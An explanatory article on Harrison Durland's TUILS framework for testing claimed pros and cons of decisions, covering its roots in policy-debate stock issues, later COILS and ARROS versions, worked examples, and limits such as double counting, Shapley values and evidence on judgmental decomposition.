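# Harrison Durland's TUILS framework for testing the pros and cons of a policy

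## Where the framework came from and how feedback changed it

TUILS (pronounced "tools") is a checklist for testing claims about the advantages and disadvantages of a decision. Harrison Durland, a former high-school policy debater, built it for claims of the form "this plan would cause X, which is good (or bad)". According to Durland, every such claim depends on four others. Counterfactuality (formerly trajectory/uniqueness, hence the T and U) is the claim that X would not happen, or not to a similar extent, without the plan. Implementation is the claim that the plan contains certain actions and that people can and would carry them out. Linkage is the claim that X would happen if they did. Significance is the claim that X is good or bad, and how much it matters. For example, someone who says that a new bus lane would shorten commutes is assuming that commutes would not shorten anyway, that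 the city can and will build the lane, that journeys would be shorter once it was built, and that the time saved is worth having.

Durland debated for a few years at school and afterwards wrote about debate theory for a coaching site. He later studied at Georgetown University, where his coursework included memos on the theft of AI models. Most of the framework's history is on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Durland has posted there as Harrison D, Marcel D and Marcel2.

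### The stock issues in policy debate

In American policy debate, the affirmative team proposes a plan under a set topic called the resolution, the negative team attacks the plan, and a judge picks a winner. The stock issues are the standard questions that the affirmative has to answer. Bates lists four in *Inherency, Strategy and Academic Debate*. Three are topicality (whether the affirmative is upholding the resolution), harms, which for Bates includes significance (whether the problem is serious enough to act on), and solvency (whether the plan can fix the problem). The fourth is inherency, and Bates spends most of the article on the trouble debaters have defining it.

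He finds several meanings in use. Some debaters take inherency to mean that the plan is the only way to get the advantages. Others ask whether a small repair or a change already coming could solve the problem without the resolution. A third group asks what is blocking the plan now, which could be a law, such as a ban on importing Mexican avocados, or the settled attitudes of legislators. Under the loosest version, the affirmative can infer that something must be blocking the plan because the harm persists and nobody has acted. Judges disagree as well. In the early twentieth century, inherency was among the heaviest burdens on an affirmative team, but by the 1990s, according to Bates, few judges would decide a round on it.

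Bates proposes a fix that comes close to what Durland later did. He would ask whether the present system will act before the harm arrives, separately for each advantage rather than once for the whole plan. Suppose the affirmative wants more money for schools and claims that pupils will learn more from now on, and that the country will keep the global leadership it would lose if schools stayed short of money for ten years. If the negative shows that the government will fund schools adequately in about five years anyway, the leadership advantage fails because the money arrives in time. The learning advantage still stands, because the plan gives pupils five extra years of better schooling.

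Writers used the terms inconsistently even on Ethos Debate, where Durland published. Another article there, which refers readers to Durland's pieces, defines inherency as whether there is a problem, a question closer to what Bates calls harms.

### From judging plans to judging single claims

Durland first tried to apply the stock issues outside competitive debate in a mid-2017 article for Ethos Debate. It recommended them for business plans, research topics and even revising for a test. One of his examples was the proposed wall on the US border. He complained that commentators on both sides argued about the costs and benefits of illegal immigration, while few asked whether a wall would substantially reduce it. At Model United Nations conferences, he found inherency the worst failing, since delegates kept proposing things that already existed in some form. Debate judges had largely stopped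 voting on inherency, but in his experience people outside debate badly needed to consider it.

The 2017 list had six entries: topicality, inherency, significance, solvency, disadvantages and alternatives. Durland already doubted that topicality belonged there. It matters in a debate competition because the rules confine the teams to the resolution. Elsewhere, he argued, an objection that something is off topic always amounts to one of the other objections. For example, "Another committee will deal with this" is a point about inherency, and "We aren't qualified to discuss it" is one about solvency or disadvantages. Whether to discuss a subject is itself a decision, and one can test it like any other.

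Durland revised the theory in another article for Ethos Debate on 17 December 2018, which contains most of what later became TUILS. The old list set out criteria for a good plan. Several entries examined the plan's advantages, but a single entry covered all of its disadvantages. "Alternatives" had its own entry, although giving up a better option is just another disadvantage of the plan. Durland turned the list into questions to ask about each advantage and disadvantage separately, so disadvantages and alternatives no longer needed their own entries.

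He also split solvency into two questions that debaters normally treated as one, whether a plan can be carried out and whether it would work if it were. He called the first feasibility or implementation. His example was a plan for airstrikes against terrorists in some region. If the plan needs more aircraft than the country has, or a base that does not exist, the strikes will not happen as described. This is a separate question from whether the strikes would weaken the terrorists.

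A reader named Joe Piroch replied under the article that good debaters already made such arguments, and that Durland was clarifying the old theory more than correcting it. Piroch also expected the new component to matter only occasionally, since the actor in a debate is usually the US government, which has plenty of resources. This is a fair point about debate, where a convention called fiat has everyone assume that the plan gets adopted and argue about what follows. The component matters more outside debate. A charity deciding how to spend $10,000 can't assume its plan will be carried out, and often needs to know first whether it has the money and the staff.

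### The comparison with importance, tractability and neglectedness

Durland came to effective altruism after debate, and soon encountered 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, describing the movement's standard heuristic for comparing problem areas. The heuristic, usually abbreviated ITN (INT in Durland's early posts), scores a problem by its importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra effort would help) and neglectedness (how little attention it already gets). By his own account, he said aloud, "wait, this is just the stock issues! … Sort of…!"

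Importance resembles significance, and tractability resembles linkage, but ITN ranks problem areas, such as malaria against nuclear war, while Durland's framework tests claims about what a particular decision will bring about. He thinks ITN achieves its breadth by relying on a shaky assumption, that a more neglected problem is a more promising one. People usually believe this because of diminishing returns, where the first money spent on a problem does more than later money. Durland's counterexample is a problem so neglected that small first investments achieve nothing, because they never cover the start-up costs. If useful work on some disease requires a million-dollar laboratory, a lone grant of $50,000 buys very little, and the absence of other funders makes the problem less promising.

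TUILS can handle this case without a general rule about neglect. The assessor compares what would happen with and without the grant, finds that the same disease would go untreated either way, and concludes that this grant's claimed advantage fails on linkage, though a larger grant might pass.

The criticism of ITN is sound, but it applies most strongly to people who treat a rough heuristic as a rule, and it doesn't make TUILS a replacement. A foundation still choosing between malaria and nuclear war has no plan whose advantages it could test, and ITN is meant to help at that earlier stage. Durland himself recommends ITN as a simple heuristic for choosing among causes, and he wrote in a footnote to his first EA Forum post on the stock issues that they might not be a full alternative to it.

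### Three posts and their readers

That first post kept the debate terms inherency, significance, feasibility and solvency, and arranged them in a two-by-two diagram. It drew no comments, though Durland had expected at least some criticism or confusion. A few months later he published a short summary as a Forum "quick take" and asked what had gone wrong.

One reader replied at length that much of the post was about Durland's own thinking and the post itself, which made the useful content hard to find. The reader thought Durland was trying to sell a new framework and should have put that effort into explaining it. The reader also could not see how to use the framework, and asked whether inherency could be given a number, where diminishing returns came in, and what to do when the parts overlapped. The reader advised him to write a short post that explained the framework and left out the commentary.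 Durland accepted most of this and promised an improved version.

The improved version was the TUILS post, which dates its predecessor to the previous year. Durland dropped the diagram and most of the debate vocabulary. He explained that debaters disagreed about what the stock issues were, that he wanted to avoid those disputes, and that newcomers tended to think "stock issues" had something to do with shares. He considered the acronym UTILS but rejected it, partly because it would tie the framework to utilitarianism.

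He described the changes as mostly renaming and rewording, but one of them also changed the meaning of significance. In the stock issues post, significance was a judgement that the present situation contained a problem and that the problem was bad. In the TUILS post, it is a judgement on X, the effect the plan is supposed to have. The newer wording suits disadvantages better, because they concern what the plan would bring and nothing need be wrong at present.

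The TUILS post also partly answers the question about numbers, since one can quantify counterfactuality by estimating how much of the effect would happen without the plan. Suppose other trends will already have removed a third of a problem, and the plan would fix three quarters of what remains. The plan then removes half of the original problem, so an advocate who promised to remove all of it has claimed twice the true benefit.

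Durland followed the advice on presentation only in part. He put the four claims in a summary at the top and worked through three examples, but he also added disclaimers, a statement of his confidence in each main claim, several lists of reasons for learning the framework and a list of its possible drawbacks. The post's only commenter liked the substance, especially the attention to implementation, and rated the content 9/10 but the clarity of presentation 3/10. The commenter recommended editing and a simpler argument. Durland later remarked that the post had one of the highest bounce rates of anything he had written, meaning that many visitors left almost at once, and that it had received fewer votes than the post it replaced.

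*The COILS Framework for Decision Analysis* is the short post that the reader of the quick take had asked for. It was online by 10 May 2022, the date of its earliest note. Durland had renamed "trajectory/uniqueness" "counterfactuality", which changed the acronym, and he now stated the four claims in four lines, with most of the qualifications in footnotes. A reader named Khorton wanted to see the framework used to criticise a decision, and another agreed that a worked example would be great. Durland replied that he had left examples out because he feared a longer post would put readers off, and he pasted in one from the TUILS post. A third reader asked where unintended consequences fitted in. In early 2023 Durland revised the wording to make it clearer that the framework is for examining individual pros and cons, not for weighing competing values against each other.

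Durland wrote a fourth version, *ARROS* (pronounced "arrows"), this time for policymakers and their overworked staff. It was published on 26 June 2023 in the *Intelligence & National Security* section of Georgetown Security Studies Review. *ARROS* keeps the four components but gives them plainer names and puts implementation first.

| Stock issues post | TUILS post | COILS post | ARROS article |
|---|---|---|---|
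| Inherency (or gap) | Trajectory/uniqueness | Counterfactuality | Reference option |
| Feasibility/implementation | Implementation | Implementation | Action details/implementation |
| Solvency | Linkage | Linkage | Results |
| Significance | Significance | Significance | Significance |

With the new name, "reference option", the user has to specify what the plan is being compared with. The earlier names suggested a comparison with doing nothing, but a policymaker is often choosing between the plan and another plan, or the same plan a year later. The article also includes the worked examples that Khorton and others had wanted in the COILS post. Durland applies all four components to two claims: that a drone strike on an insurgent leader would reduce the insurgency's activity, and that US export controls on semiconductors would push China into making its own.

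## The four claims behind every pro and con

In *The COILS Framework for Decision Analysis*, Durland separates the predicted effect (X) from what people will actually do if they adopt the plan (Y). Implementation is about Y, and linkage is about whether X will occur once people have done Y. For each of the four claims, the assessor asks a question that differs slightly between advantages and disadvantages.

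| Component | Asked of an advantage | Asked of a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuality | Would the benefit arrive anyway? | Would the harm happen anyway? |
| Implementation | Can and will people do what the plan describes, with the money and time they have? | Does the plan really contain the feature that the critic objects to? |
| Linkage | Once people have carried out the plan, does the benefit appear? | Once people have carried out the plan, does the harm appear? |
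| Significance | How good is the benefit? | How bad is the harm? |

The implementation question changes most between advantages and disadvantages. With an advantage, the usual worry is that the planners have overestimated what they can do. With a disadvantage, the critic may have misread the plan, so the assessor should check its details. Durland's example is a grandfather clause, which exempts whatever existed before a rule came in. Suppose a city wants to require sprinklers in blocks of flats, and landlords object that the cost would bankrupt the owners of old blocks. If the rule has a grandfather clause, those owners don't have to install sprinklers, so the objection fails on implementation even if the landlords are right about the cost.

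If there is no such clause, the landlords still have to defend three claims: that the owners would not go bankrupt anyway, that the bill is large enough to bankrupt them, and that their bankruptcy matters. It might matter less if other companies would buy the blocks and the tenants could stay. Counterfactuality is a matter of degree here, which is why Durland added "to a similar extent". If ten owners would go bankrupt without the rule and twelve with it, the landlords can blame the rule for only two of the bankruptcies.

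### Comparing two worlds

Counterfactuality is a prediction of what the world would be like without the plan, and linkage is a prediction of what it would be like with the plan, to the extent that people manage to carry it out. Neither involves a judgement about good or bad, which comes in with significance, the value placed on the difference between the two.

The assessor has to say what would happen without the plan, because an effect is always relative to some alternative. In *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, Greenland (2005) gives the example that smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, but can prevent it compared with smoking two packs a day. *ARROS* includes a "reference option" for this reason.

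A yes-or-no effect either happens or doesn't in each of the two worlds, which gives four combinations. Epidemiologists sort people the same way, by whether they would fall ill with and without some exposure. The last column gives the standard names for the four types, as listed in *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025).

| X with the plan? | X without the plan? | Result for the claim "this plan would cause X" | Epidemiologists' name |
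|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It stands, provided X matters | Causal |
| Yes | Yes | It fails on counterfactuality | Doomed |
| No | No | It fails on linkage | Immune |
| No | Yes | It is the reverse of the truth | Preventive |

Take the claim that a new bus lane would shorten commutes. The claim holds if journeys get shorter only when the city builds the lane. It fails on counterfactuality if a large employer is about to leave the city centre, because traffic will thin out and journeys will get shorter with or without the lane. It fails on linkage if the delay is at a bridge that the lane doesn't reach, because building the lane won't shorten journeys.

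Durland discusses both kinds of failure, but not that a supposed advantage can turn out to be a disadvantage, which follows from the same comparison. Suppose traffic is about to thin out, but the new lane would take so much road from cars that queues block the junctions the buses also use. Journeys would have become shorter without the lane, but the lane prevents this. The claimed advantage then fails on both counterfactuality and linkage, and journeys are longer than they would have been without the lane.

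Reversals are easy to miss when a plan affects many people, because an average can obscure them. In Suzuki's hypothetical population, the exposure causes the outcome in 23% of people and prevents it in 14%. The overall risk rises by only nine percentage points, although the exposure changes the outcome for more than a third of the population. Similarly, a bus lane could save bus passengers ten minutes and delay drivers by eight. An assessor who looks only at the average commute will find a small benefit and miss both effects, so testing a separate claim for each group is better.

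### Why linkage does not assert causation

Linkage is the claim that X occurs in the world where people do Y. Durland says in a footnote to the COILS post that this is weaker than "Y causes X". Suppose a mayor says that if the city holds a jobs fair in spring, unemployment will be lower by autumn. If unemployment is falling anyway, the mayor is right even if the fair has no effect. The fair caused the drop only if unemployment would have been higher without it, which is the counterfactuality claim. Linkage and counterfactuality together therefore imply that Y causes X.

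Durland admits that he usually words the linkage question causally, asking how far the plan would fix the problem, because this feels more natural. He thinks this is fine as long as he remembers to account for counterfactuality, but it can lead to double counting. Someone who estimates how much of the fall in unemployment is due to the fair has already excluded the part that would have happened anyway, and shouldn't subtract it again under counterfactuality.

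The framework's sense of "cause" is also narrower than the everyday one. Suppose a donor pays for a clinic that a second donor would otherwise have funded. Most people would say the first donor's money built the clinic, but the clinic would have been built anyway, so the claimed advantage of the donation fails on counterfactuality. Philosophers have tried to define causation by asking whether the effect would have occurred without the cause, and backup cases like this one are a standard difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple definition of this kind. This difficulty matters less for Durland's framework, because a donor mainly needs to know what difference the gift would make.

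Only one of the two worlds will ever exist, so anyone checking the claim afterwards has to estimate the other. Comparing journey times before and after the city built the lane can give the wrong answer. If fuel prices rose in the same year and kept cars off the road, the comparison would count the effect of fuel prices as an effect of the lane. Greenland calls this error confounding. The earlier figures are used to estimate journey times in a world without the lane, but those times would have changed too.

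### The tobacco campaign

One of Durland's examples is a proposal to fund an advocacy campaign for tighter cigarette controls in a developing country. Its main claimed advantage is fewer deaths from smoking.

On counterfactuality, Durland notices that a common argument for such a campaign can also count against it. Its backers may say that it will probably succeed because support for reform is growing, but in that case the law, or a slightly weaker one, has a decent chance of passing without the campaign. Other funders may also be about to pay for the same work. On implementation, the assessor asks whether the backers have the money and can keep to their timetable, and whether the country restricts foreign funding of campaigns.

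Linkage has two steps in this example: the campaign has to get a law passed, and the law has to reduce deaths. Durland calls this a recursion of the framework. The law is itself a plan, and "this law would reduce deaths" is an advantage that depends on four claims of its own. Smoking might decline without the law. Officials might not enforce it, or it might exempt the small kiosks where most people buy cigarettes. Smokers might switch to smuggled brands. Enforcement needs a plan too, so the analysis could continue for a long time. It is sensible to stop when more detail would no longer change the decision.

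To judge significance, Durland assumes the utilitarian view that people's wellbeing is what matters, and asks how much wellbeing a fall in smoking deaths would bring. One measure is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts years of life but gives less weight to years in poor health. If other environmental hazards also shorten lives in the country, people who avoid dying from smoking may gain fewer healthy years than the campaign's backers expect.

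The gain also depends on how a death is prevented. Greenland imagines a lifelong heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. He might have lived far longer if someone had persuaded him never to start, because his risk of heart disease would have been lower too, whereas if a new chemotherapy had cured the cancer, he might have died of a heart attack soon afterwards. This favors tobacco control, which reduces several risks at once. But Greenland also warns against judging a policy by what would happen if the problem were eliminated entirely, because that makes achievable gains look much too large. The estimate should be of what an anti-smoking campaign would achieve, given that many people will still smoke.

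Some invented numbers show how the answers combine. Suppose the backers say the campaign would prevent 900 deaths a year. If existing trends would prevent a third of those deaths anyway, the campaign can prevent 600 at most. If it would prevent only three quarters of those, the figure drops to 450. (Both fractions come from Durland's example, where they halve a plan's benefit.) If the backers carry out only 80% of the campaign, and the benefit shrinks in proportion, 360 remain. The backers may also have assumed that each person saved would gain 20 healthy years when 15 is more realistic. The benefit is then 5,400 healthy years instead of 18,000, or 30% of the original claim, although no single correction removed more than a third.

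### Multiplying, and when not to

Durland suggests this kind of multiplication as a rough shortcut. It works in the example because three quarters is a share of the deaths that would still happen without the campaign. A strict answer to the linkage question would count all the deaths avoided in the world with the full campaign, which is 750 of the 900, 300 because of existing trends and 450 because of the campaign. Multiplying 750 by two thirds to allow for the trends would give 500, which is wrong. When the figures are total deaths avoided with and without the campaign, the assessor should subtract one from the other, and 750 minus 300 gives the correct 450.

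A worked example in *ARROS* uses both steps. An advocate says that a surveillance drone is 80% likely to obtain a piece of information, and implies that nobody will obtain it otherwise. A sceptical analyst puts the chance at 50% with the drone and 20% without it, and thinks the information is worth 67% of what the advocate said. On the analyst's estimates, the drone adds 30 percentage points. Multiplying by 67% leaves about 20 points, a quarter of the advocate's 80. Multiplying throughout, instead of subtracting the 20%, would have given about a third.

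The shortcut is most reliable when one of the four claims fails completely, because an advantage needs all four. If the country bans foreign-funded campaigns and the backers have no local money, the campaign prevents no deaths, however well the law would have worked. The same is true if the law is certain to pass anyway or wouldn't reduce smoking. But a failed claim rules out only the advantage that depends on it. A campaign that fails to change the law might still persuade some people to quit, which is a separate advantage to test.

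Multiplication can mislead badly when a policy is only partly implemented, because half the effort does not always bring half the result. Durland's examples are a pollutant that harms health only above a certain level, and a programme that stops working altogether when it loses half its budget. Advocacy also has a sharp threshold, since a bill that falls one vote short prevents no deaths. "80% implemented" could therefore mean two different things in the tobacco example. If there is an 80% chance that the campaign goes ahead in full and a 20% chance that it never starts, 360 is the right average. If the campaign is certain to go ahead with 80% of its budget, the answer could be anything from zero, if the missing money would have won the deciding votes, to the full 450, if it would not have changed any votes. It is safer to estimate the outcome for each way the campaign might turn out, and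 then weight each outcome by its probability.

Smoking is a real case where half the change brings less than half the benefit. Tasdighi, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Association between cigarette smoking status, intensity, and cessation duration with long-term incidence*, pooled 22 studies covering 323,826 adults. After adjusting for age, education and health, they found that people who smoked 16 to 20 cigarettes a day died at 2.75 times the rate of people who had never smoked, compared with 2.14 times for those who smoked 6 to 10. People who smoked roughly half as much therefore had an excess risk only about a third lower. The study compared different people, who mostly reported their smoking once, so it doesn't directly show what happens to a smoker who cuts down. Still, the results matter for judging policy. Suppose one law halved cigarette sales by getting half of all smokers to quit,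 and another did so by getting every smoker to halve their intake. An assessor who looked only at sales would score the two laws the same, but the results suggest that the first would save more lives.

### Significance without utilitarianism

The tobacco example measures significance in wellbeing, but Durland argues that the framework also works for people who reject utilitarianism. His example uses deontology, the view that some acts are wrong because they break a duty, whatever good they do. He suggests that a deontological disadvantage could take this form: if we do nothing, we do not do X; carrying out the plan would involve our doing X; and doing X is bad because it violates a duty.

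Suppose the tobacco campaigners plan to publish invented statistics, and X is the lie itself. Linkage then adds almost nothing to implementation, because carrying out the plan as written already means telling the lie. Counterfactuality depends on how the critic words the claim. If X is "someone misleads the public about smoking", the objection may fail, since tobacco companies might do that anyway. The objection stands if X is "we mislead the public about smoking", because the campaigners would not be lying if they dropped the plan. Durland's version has the "we", and a deontologist who thinks people are responsible above all for their own acts needs to keep it.

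## Do the four claims cover every objection, and does using them help?

Durland makes two main claims for the framework, and in the TUILS post he estimated how likely each was to be true. He was more than 85% sure that the framework is logically valid, meaning that the four claims leave nothing out and don't overlap, with a possible exception for implementation and linkage. He had moderate confidence in that estimate. He was more than 75% sure that people in effective altruism would find something like it worth learning, at least casually, but he had low confidence in that estimate. He had never debated the question at length with anyone outside policy debate, and he knew that years of practice influenced his view of how useful and easy the framework was.

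### Why four claims might be enough

Suppose that "this plan would cause X, which is good" is true exactly when counterfactuality (C), implementation (I), linkage (L) and significance (S) are all true. By a basic rule of logic, not-(C and I and L and S) is the same as not-C or not-I or not-L or not-S. Anyone who shows that the advantage is false has therefore shown that at least one of the four claims is false, so the four claims cover every possible rebuttal.

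The four claims cover every objection to an advantage only if the advantage must be real whenever all four are true. Durland set out his reasoning for this as numbered premises in a reply to Joe Piroch under his 2018 article for Ethos Debate. The premises are that the world is at point A (his example is high immigration) and will stay there under present policy, that the plan would lead people to take certain actions, that those actions would bring the world to point B, with lower immigration, and that point B is morally better than point A. If all of these are true, the plan makes the world better in this respect than it would otherwise have been, so no further claim is needed.

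The argument works because the categories are so wide. Together they cover the world without the plan, the contents of the plan, the world with the plan, and the value of the difference. But someone can go through all four and still miss the fatal objection. Knowing that every fault in a car is either in the engine or somewhere else doesn't help a mechanic find it. Durland's categories are more informative than that, but much of the practical help comes from the narrower questions he lists under each, such as whether some future change will make the plan obsolete.

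Piroch argued that the other team can't fairly debate a plan so vague that nobody knows how the government would carry it out. This objection seems to fall outside the categories, but Durland split it in two. Vagueness makes the plan's advantages uncertain, which is a point about implementation. Unfairness is a reason not to vote for the team that proposed the plan, and voting for a team is a separate decision with its own disadvantages. Outside debate, too, a councillor may refuse to approve a half-written plan tonight without objecting to the plan itself.

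### Objections that leave the advantage standing

A reader of *The COILS Framework for Decision Analysis* asked which of the four claims a critic is attacking when they say that a plan will also have an unintended bad effect, Z, that outweighs its advantage, X. Durland answered that the critic is attacking none of them. Z is a separate disadvantage, and saying that it outweighs X redirects the discussion without challenging X. The objection falls under significance only if the critic means that X is worth less than the advocate said.

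The answer is consistent, but it shows that the completeness claim covers only rebuttals to a single advantage or disadvantage, whereas most people who object to a plan object to the whole plan. Suppose a council wants to close a street to traffic so that children can play there. All four claims about that benefit may be true, and ambulances may still take longer to reach the houses. The assessor can test the delay like any other disadvantage once someone raises it, but nothing in the four claims prompts anyone to do so.

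In 2017, Durland wrote for Ethos Debate that he had never met a legitimate argument that didn't fit somewhere on his longer list. That list included prompts in its entries for disadvantages and alternatives. TUILS lacks these two prompts, so anyone using it should first write down the plan's likely effects, including effects on people its advocates haven't mentioned.

The four claims also don't settle how to weigh the advantages that survive. A former debater argues in Ethos Debate's *Fact check stock issues are not a required burden* that the stock issues are good for sorting arguments but can't decide a round, because nobody can say how much inherency or solvency is enough. He would scale each advantage and disadvantage by how far the plan brings it about, then subtract the disadvantages from the advantages. A reader asked what happens when the negative team refutes every advantage but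 offers no disadvantages. The debater replied that the scores are then equal and a judge may feel there is no harm in trying, so the negative should at least mention the wasted money. Users of TUILS face the same problem, because when all of a plan's advantages have failed, its cost is the only reason to reject it, and someone has to list that cost as a disadvantage.

In 2023 Durland added a caveat about double counting. For example, an advocate might say that a plan will save $1 billion a year and, separately, that it will create 10,000 jobs a year, when the jobs are just a further effect of the savings. Each claim could pass all four tests, but adding them together would be a mistake, because firms that spend the $1 billion on 10,000 salaries of $100,000 no longer have it as profit.

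Durland suggests that one could treat the overlap as a fault in significance, because the value placed on the savings ignores what the advocate has counted elsewhere. He accepts that some readers will find this shaky, and they would be right, because listing a second item doesn't make the savings less valuable. His other suggestion, to evaluate all the plan's effects together as one large argument, works better. The four claims then apply to the total, which is too big if it includes the same money twice. But the assessor still has to notice the overlap, and the framework doesn't help with that.

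### A better use of the same money

Another common objection is that the money would do more good elsewhere. Durland counts a forgone alternative as a disadvantage of the plan, so the four claims should apply to it. Suppose a charity plans to spend $10,000 on a clinic that would save three lives, and a critic says that vaccines would save five. The disadvantage is that funding the clinic would stop the charity from buying the vaccines, and the assessor can test it in the usual way:

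- **Counterfactuality:** Would the charity fail to buy the vaccines anyway, perhaps because the trustees would leave the money in the bank?
- **Implementation:** Does the clinic really use up the whole budget? In 2017 Durland's test for an alternative was whether its supporters could answer "Why not do both?"
- **Linkage:** Would the children go unvaccinated, or would another donor pay?
- **Significance:** How bad would it be to lose the five lives?

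The first question can rule out a disadvantage even when the critic's advice is good. If the trustees would never have bought vaccines, the disadvantage fails on counterfactuality, even though they could buy them and would save more lives if they did. The critic is comparing the clinic with the best option available, while the test compares it with what would probably happen otherwise. The assessor can fix this by making the vaccines the "reference option", as in *ARROS*, but none of the four claims determines which alternative to name.

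An assessor can also easily subtract the vaccines twice. Funding the clinic saves two fewer lives than buying vaccines. If the assessor starts from that figure and then lists the five lives lost by not buying vaccines as a disadvantage, they will conclude that the clinic is seven lives worse.

### When several people produce one effect

Counterfactuality is harder to apply when an effect depends on several people. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, criticises the practice of measuring someone's impact as the value of the world with them minus its value without them. The problem also affects Durland's framework, though Sempere wasn't writing about it.

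Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either man had not, the other still would have, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though calculus was very valuable. Counterfactual impacts can also add up to more than the total good produced. If Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, each has a counterfactual impact of 15 units, because the project would have failed if either had not given.

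Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time. The shares always add up to the total. Whichever of Newton and Leibniz comes first adds everything and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. With Alice and Bob, the first donor adds nothing and the second adds 15, so each gets 7.5.

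Sempere argues that the choice of measure can change what people do. Suppose Alice and Bob could each fund a smaller project alone, worth 10 units. Apart they would produce 20 units, but if each pursues the largest counterfactual impact, they may both choose the shared project and produce only 15. This happens only if each expects the other to join the shared project. If Alice knows that Bob will fund his own, her $1,000 would achieve nothing in the shared one, and the counterfactual test correctly sends her elsewhere. The test is also right if Bob has already paid into the shared project and can't get his money back, since Alice can then add 15 units by joining him and only 10 by not doing so. If she credited herself with 7.5 units for joining, she would make the worse choice. (She can avoid this by treating Bob's payment as fixed when she calculates her Shapley value.)

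Counterfactual reasoning gives worse results when nobody has committed yet and everyone reasons alone. Sempere imagines ten people who could each copy GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage, 10 million units, and all ten people release their copies. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have released it anyway, so the disadvantage "my releasing it would cause harm" fails on counterfactuality for all ten, even though the harm happens. The Shapley value, by contrast, assigns each person a tenth of the harm.

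Durland's caveats don't cover this case, but a user of TUILS can deal with it by testing the plan "all ten of us release the model" instead. The harm would not happen without that plan, so the objection stands. Someone first has to notice that the ten could decide together. The four claims don't show how to divide the blame afterwards.

### Where the categories blur

Durland is more confident that the four claims cover every objection than that they do not overlap. He calls them "at least mostly mutually exclusive" and says it is often more efficient not to argue over the exact border between implementation and linkage, or between linkage and significance.

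Suppose a school offers free breakfasts so that pupils will learn more, and half the pupils never come. If the plan is to serve breakfast, the school has implemented it fully and the weakness is in linkage. If the plan is to feed the pupils, the school has implemented only half of it. Either description works as long as the assessor doesn't halve the benefit under both implementation and linkage, which would reduce it to a quarter.

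Whether a prediction falls under linkage or significance depends on which effect the assessor chooses as X. In the tobacco example, X was fewer deaths from smoking, so the number of healthy years each person would gain came under significance, although it is a factual prediction. If X had been "more healthy years", the same prediction would have come under linkage.

Durland had noticed a similar problem in *Introducing the stock issues framework*, his first Forum post on the subject. Debaters often say that a tariff exists (inherency) and that it causes economic harm (significance), but the second statement is largely a causal claim. Strictly, significance should contain only the judgement that the harm is bad. But a critic can then ask whether economic harm, death or even suffering is bad in itself, since they could describe suffering as just a state of the neurons. Durland avoids this by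 using significance in a looser sense.

Blurred borders between the categories don't make the framework incomplete, since an objection on a border still belongs to at least one category. They are more of a problem in groups, where two people may put the same objection under different names, because a shared vocabulary is supposed to be one of the framework's benefits.

### The case for learning it

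Durland's main argument is that the four questions make people examine claims they would like to believe. Someone who already favours a plan tends to accept its advantages without much thought, and the checklist at least makes them ask whether the benefit would arrive anyway. It also gives a group common names for objections. His indirect reasons are that breaking a hard question into parts generally helps, that people in effective altruism already find ITN useful, and that debaters presumably had good reasons for adopting the stock issues. He admits that his direct and indirect reasons overlap, so adding them up might count the same benefit twice.

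Debaters' practice is weak support for the framework. Debates need agreed categories partly because a judge has to pick a winner, and even judges had largely stopped voting on inherency.

Durland also lists drawbacks. The framework takes time to learn, and it can slow down decisions that people would have got right by intuition. It might keep people from using a better method. It can also make an analysis seem more credible than it is, which is probably the most serious drawback, because guesses sorted under four headings look more rigorous than a single guess.

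Durland thinks one of the biggest objections is that a good idea available for so long should already have spread. He offers three replies, without much confidence in any of them. People could have formalised ITN long before they did, and it still turned out to be useful. Something like TUILS probably exists already under other names. And the framework might be worth learning only once many people in a community use it.

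The second reply weakens the case for TUILS, because people who already do this under another name will gain little from learning it. The EA Forum's reference page *Counterfactual reasoning* already recommends comparing an action with its alternatives and considering whether someone else would do it instead. Readers who know that page may learn more from the framework's questions about implementation. The third reply is plausible for the shared vocabulary, but one person can check their own assumptions without waiting for anyone else. Still, the objection isn't strong evidence against the framework, since useful methods can spread slowly for many reasons, including poor presentation.

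### Does breaking a judgement into parts improve it?

No known study has tested TUILS itself. The closest evidence comes from research on decomposition, in which people judge the parts of a question separately and then combine the answers.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. The participants made 1,078 estimates across ten problems. Decomposition helped with five of the six problems with answers in the millions or more. For the number of car accidents a year in the United States, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and decomposed estimates by a factor of less than 2. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the overall gain on these six problems as roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure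 by subtracting one error ratio from another. The median error fell from a factor of about 27 to about 8.5, which is still a large improvement.

Decomposition made the estimates worse for three of the four problems with small answers. When people estimated how many Argentines move to the United States each year, their typical error rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. They were as uncertain about the parts as about the whole, so splitting the question gave them more chances to go wrong. The same can happen with policy questions, since someone who doesn't know whether a campaign will reduce smoking may know just as little about whether a legislature will pass the law or whether officials will enforce it.

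MacGregor and Armstrong also warn about errors in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. With four such parts, the product is more than double the true figure. An enthusiast is likely to overrate every part of a favourite plan, so multiplying the four answers could make the bias worse.

Multiplying probabilities can also make estimates too low. Four steps that each have an 80% chance give a combined chance of 41%, but only if success at one step doesn't make the next more likely. A government that finds the money for a plan may also be more likely to run it well. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, an EA Forum review, cites several writers who argue that multiplying probabilities in this way reliably underestimates the chance of an event. The review found little evidence on whether the method improves yes-or-no forecasts.

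Decomposition may not correct overconfidence about implementation either. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* reports two experiments in which advanced programming students estimated how long whole projects and their subtasks would take them. The students' ranges were far too narrow, with almost half of the actual times falling in the 1% tails, and splitting the projects into subtasks did not change this.

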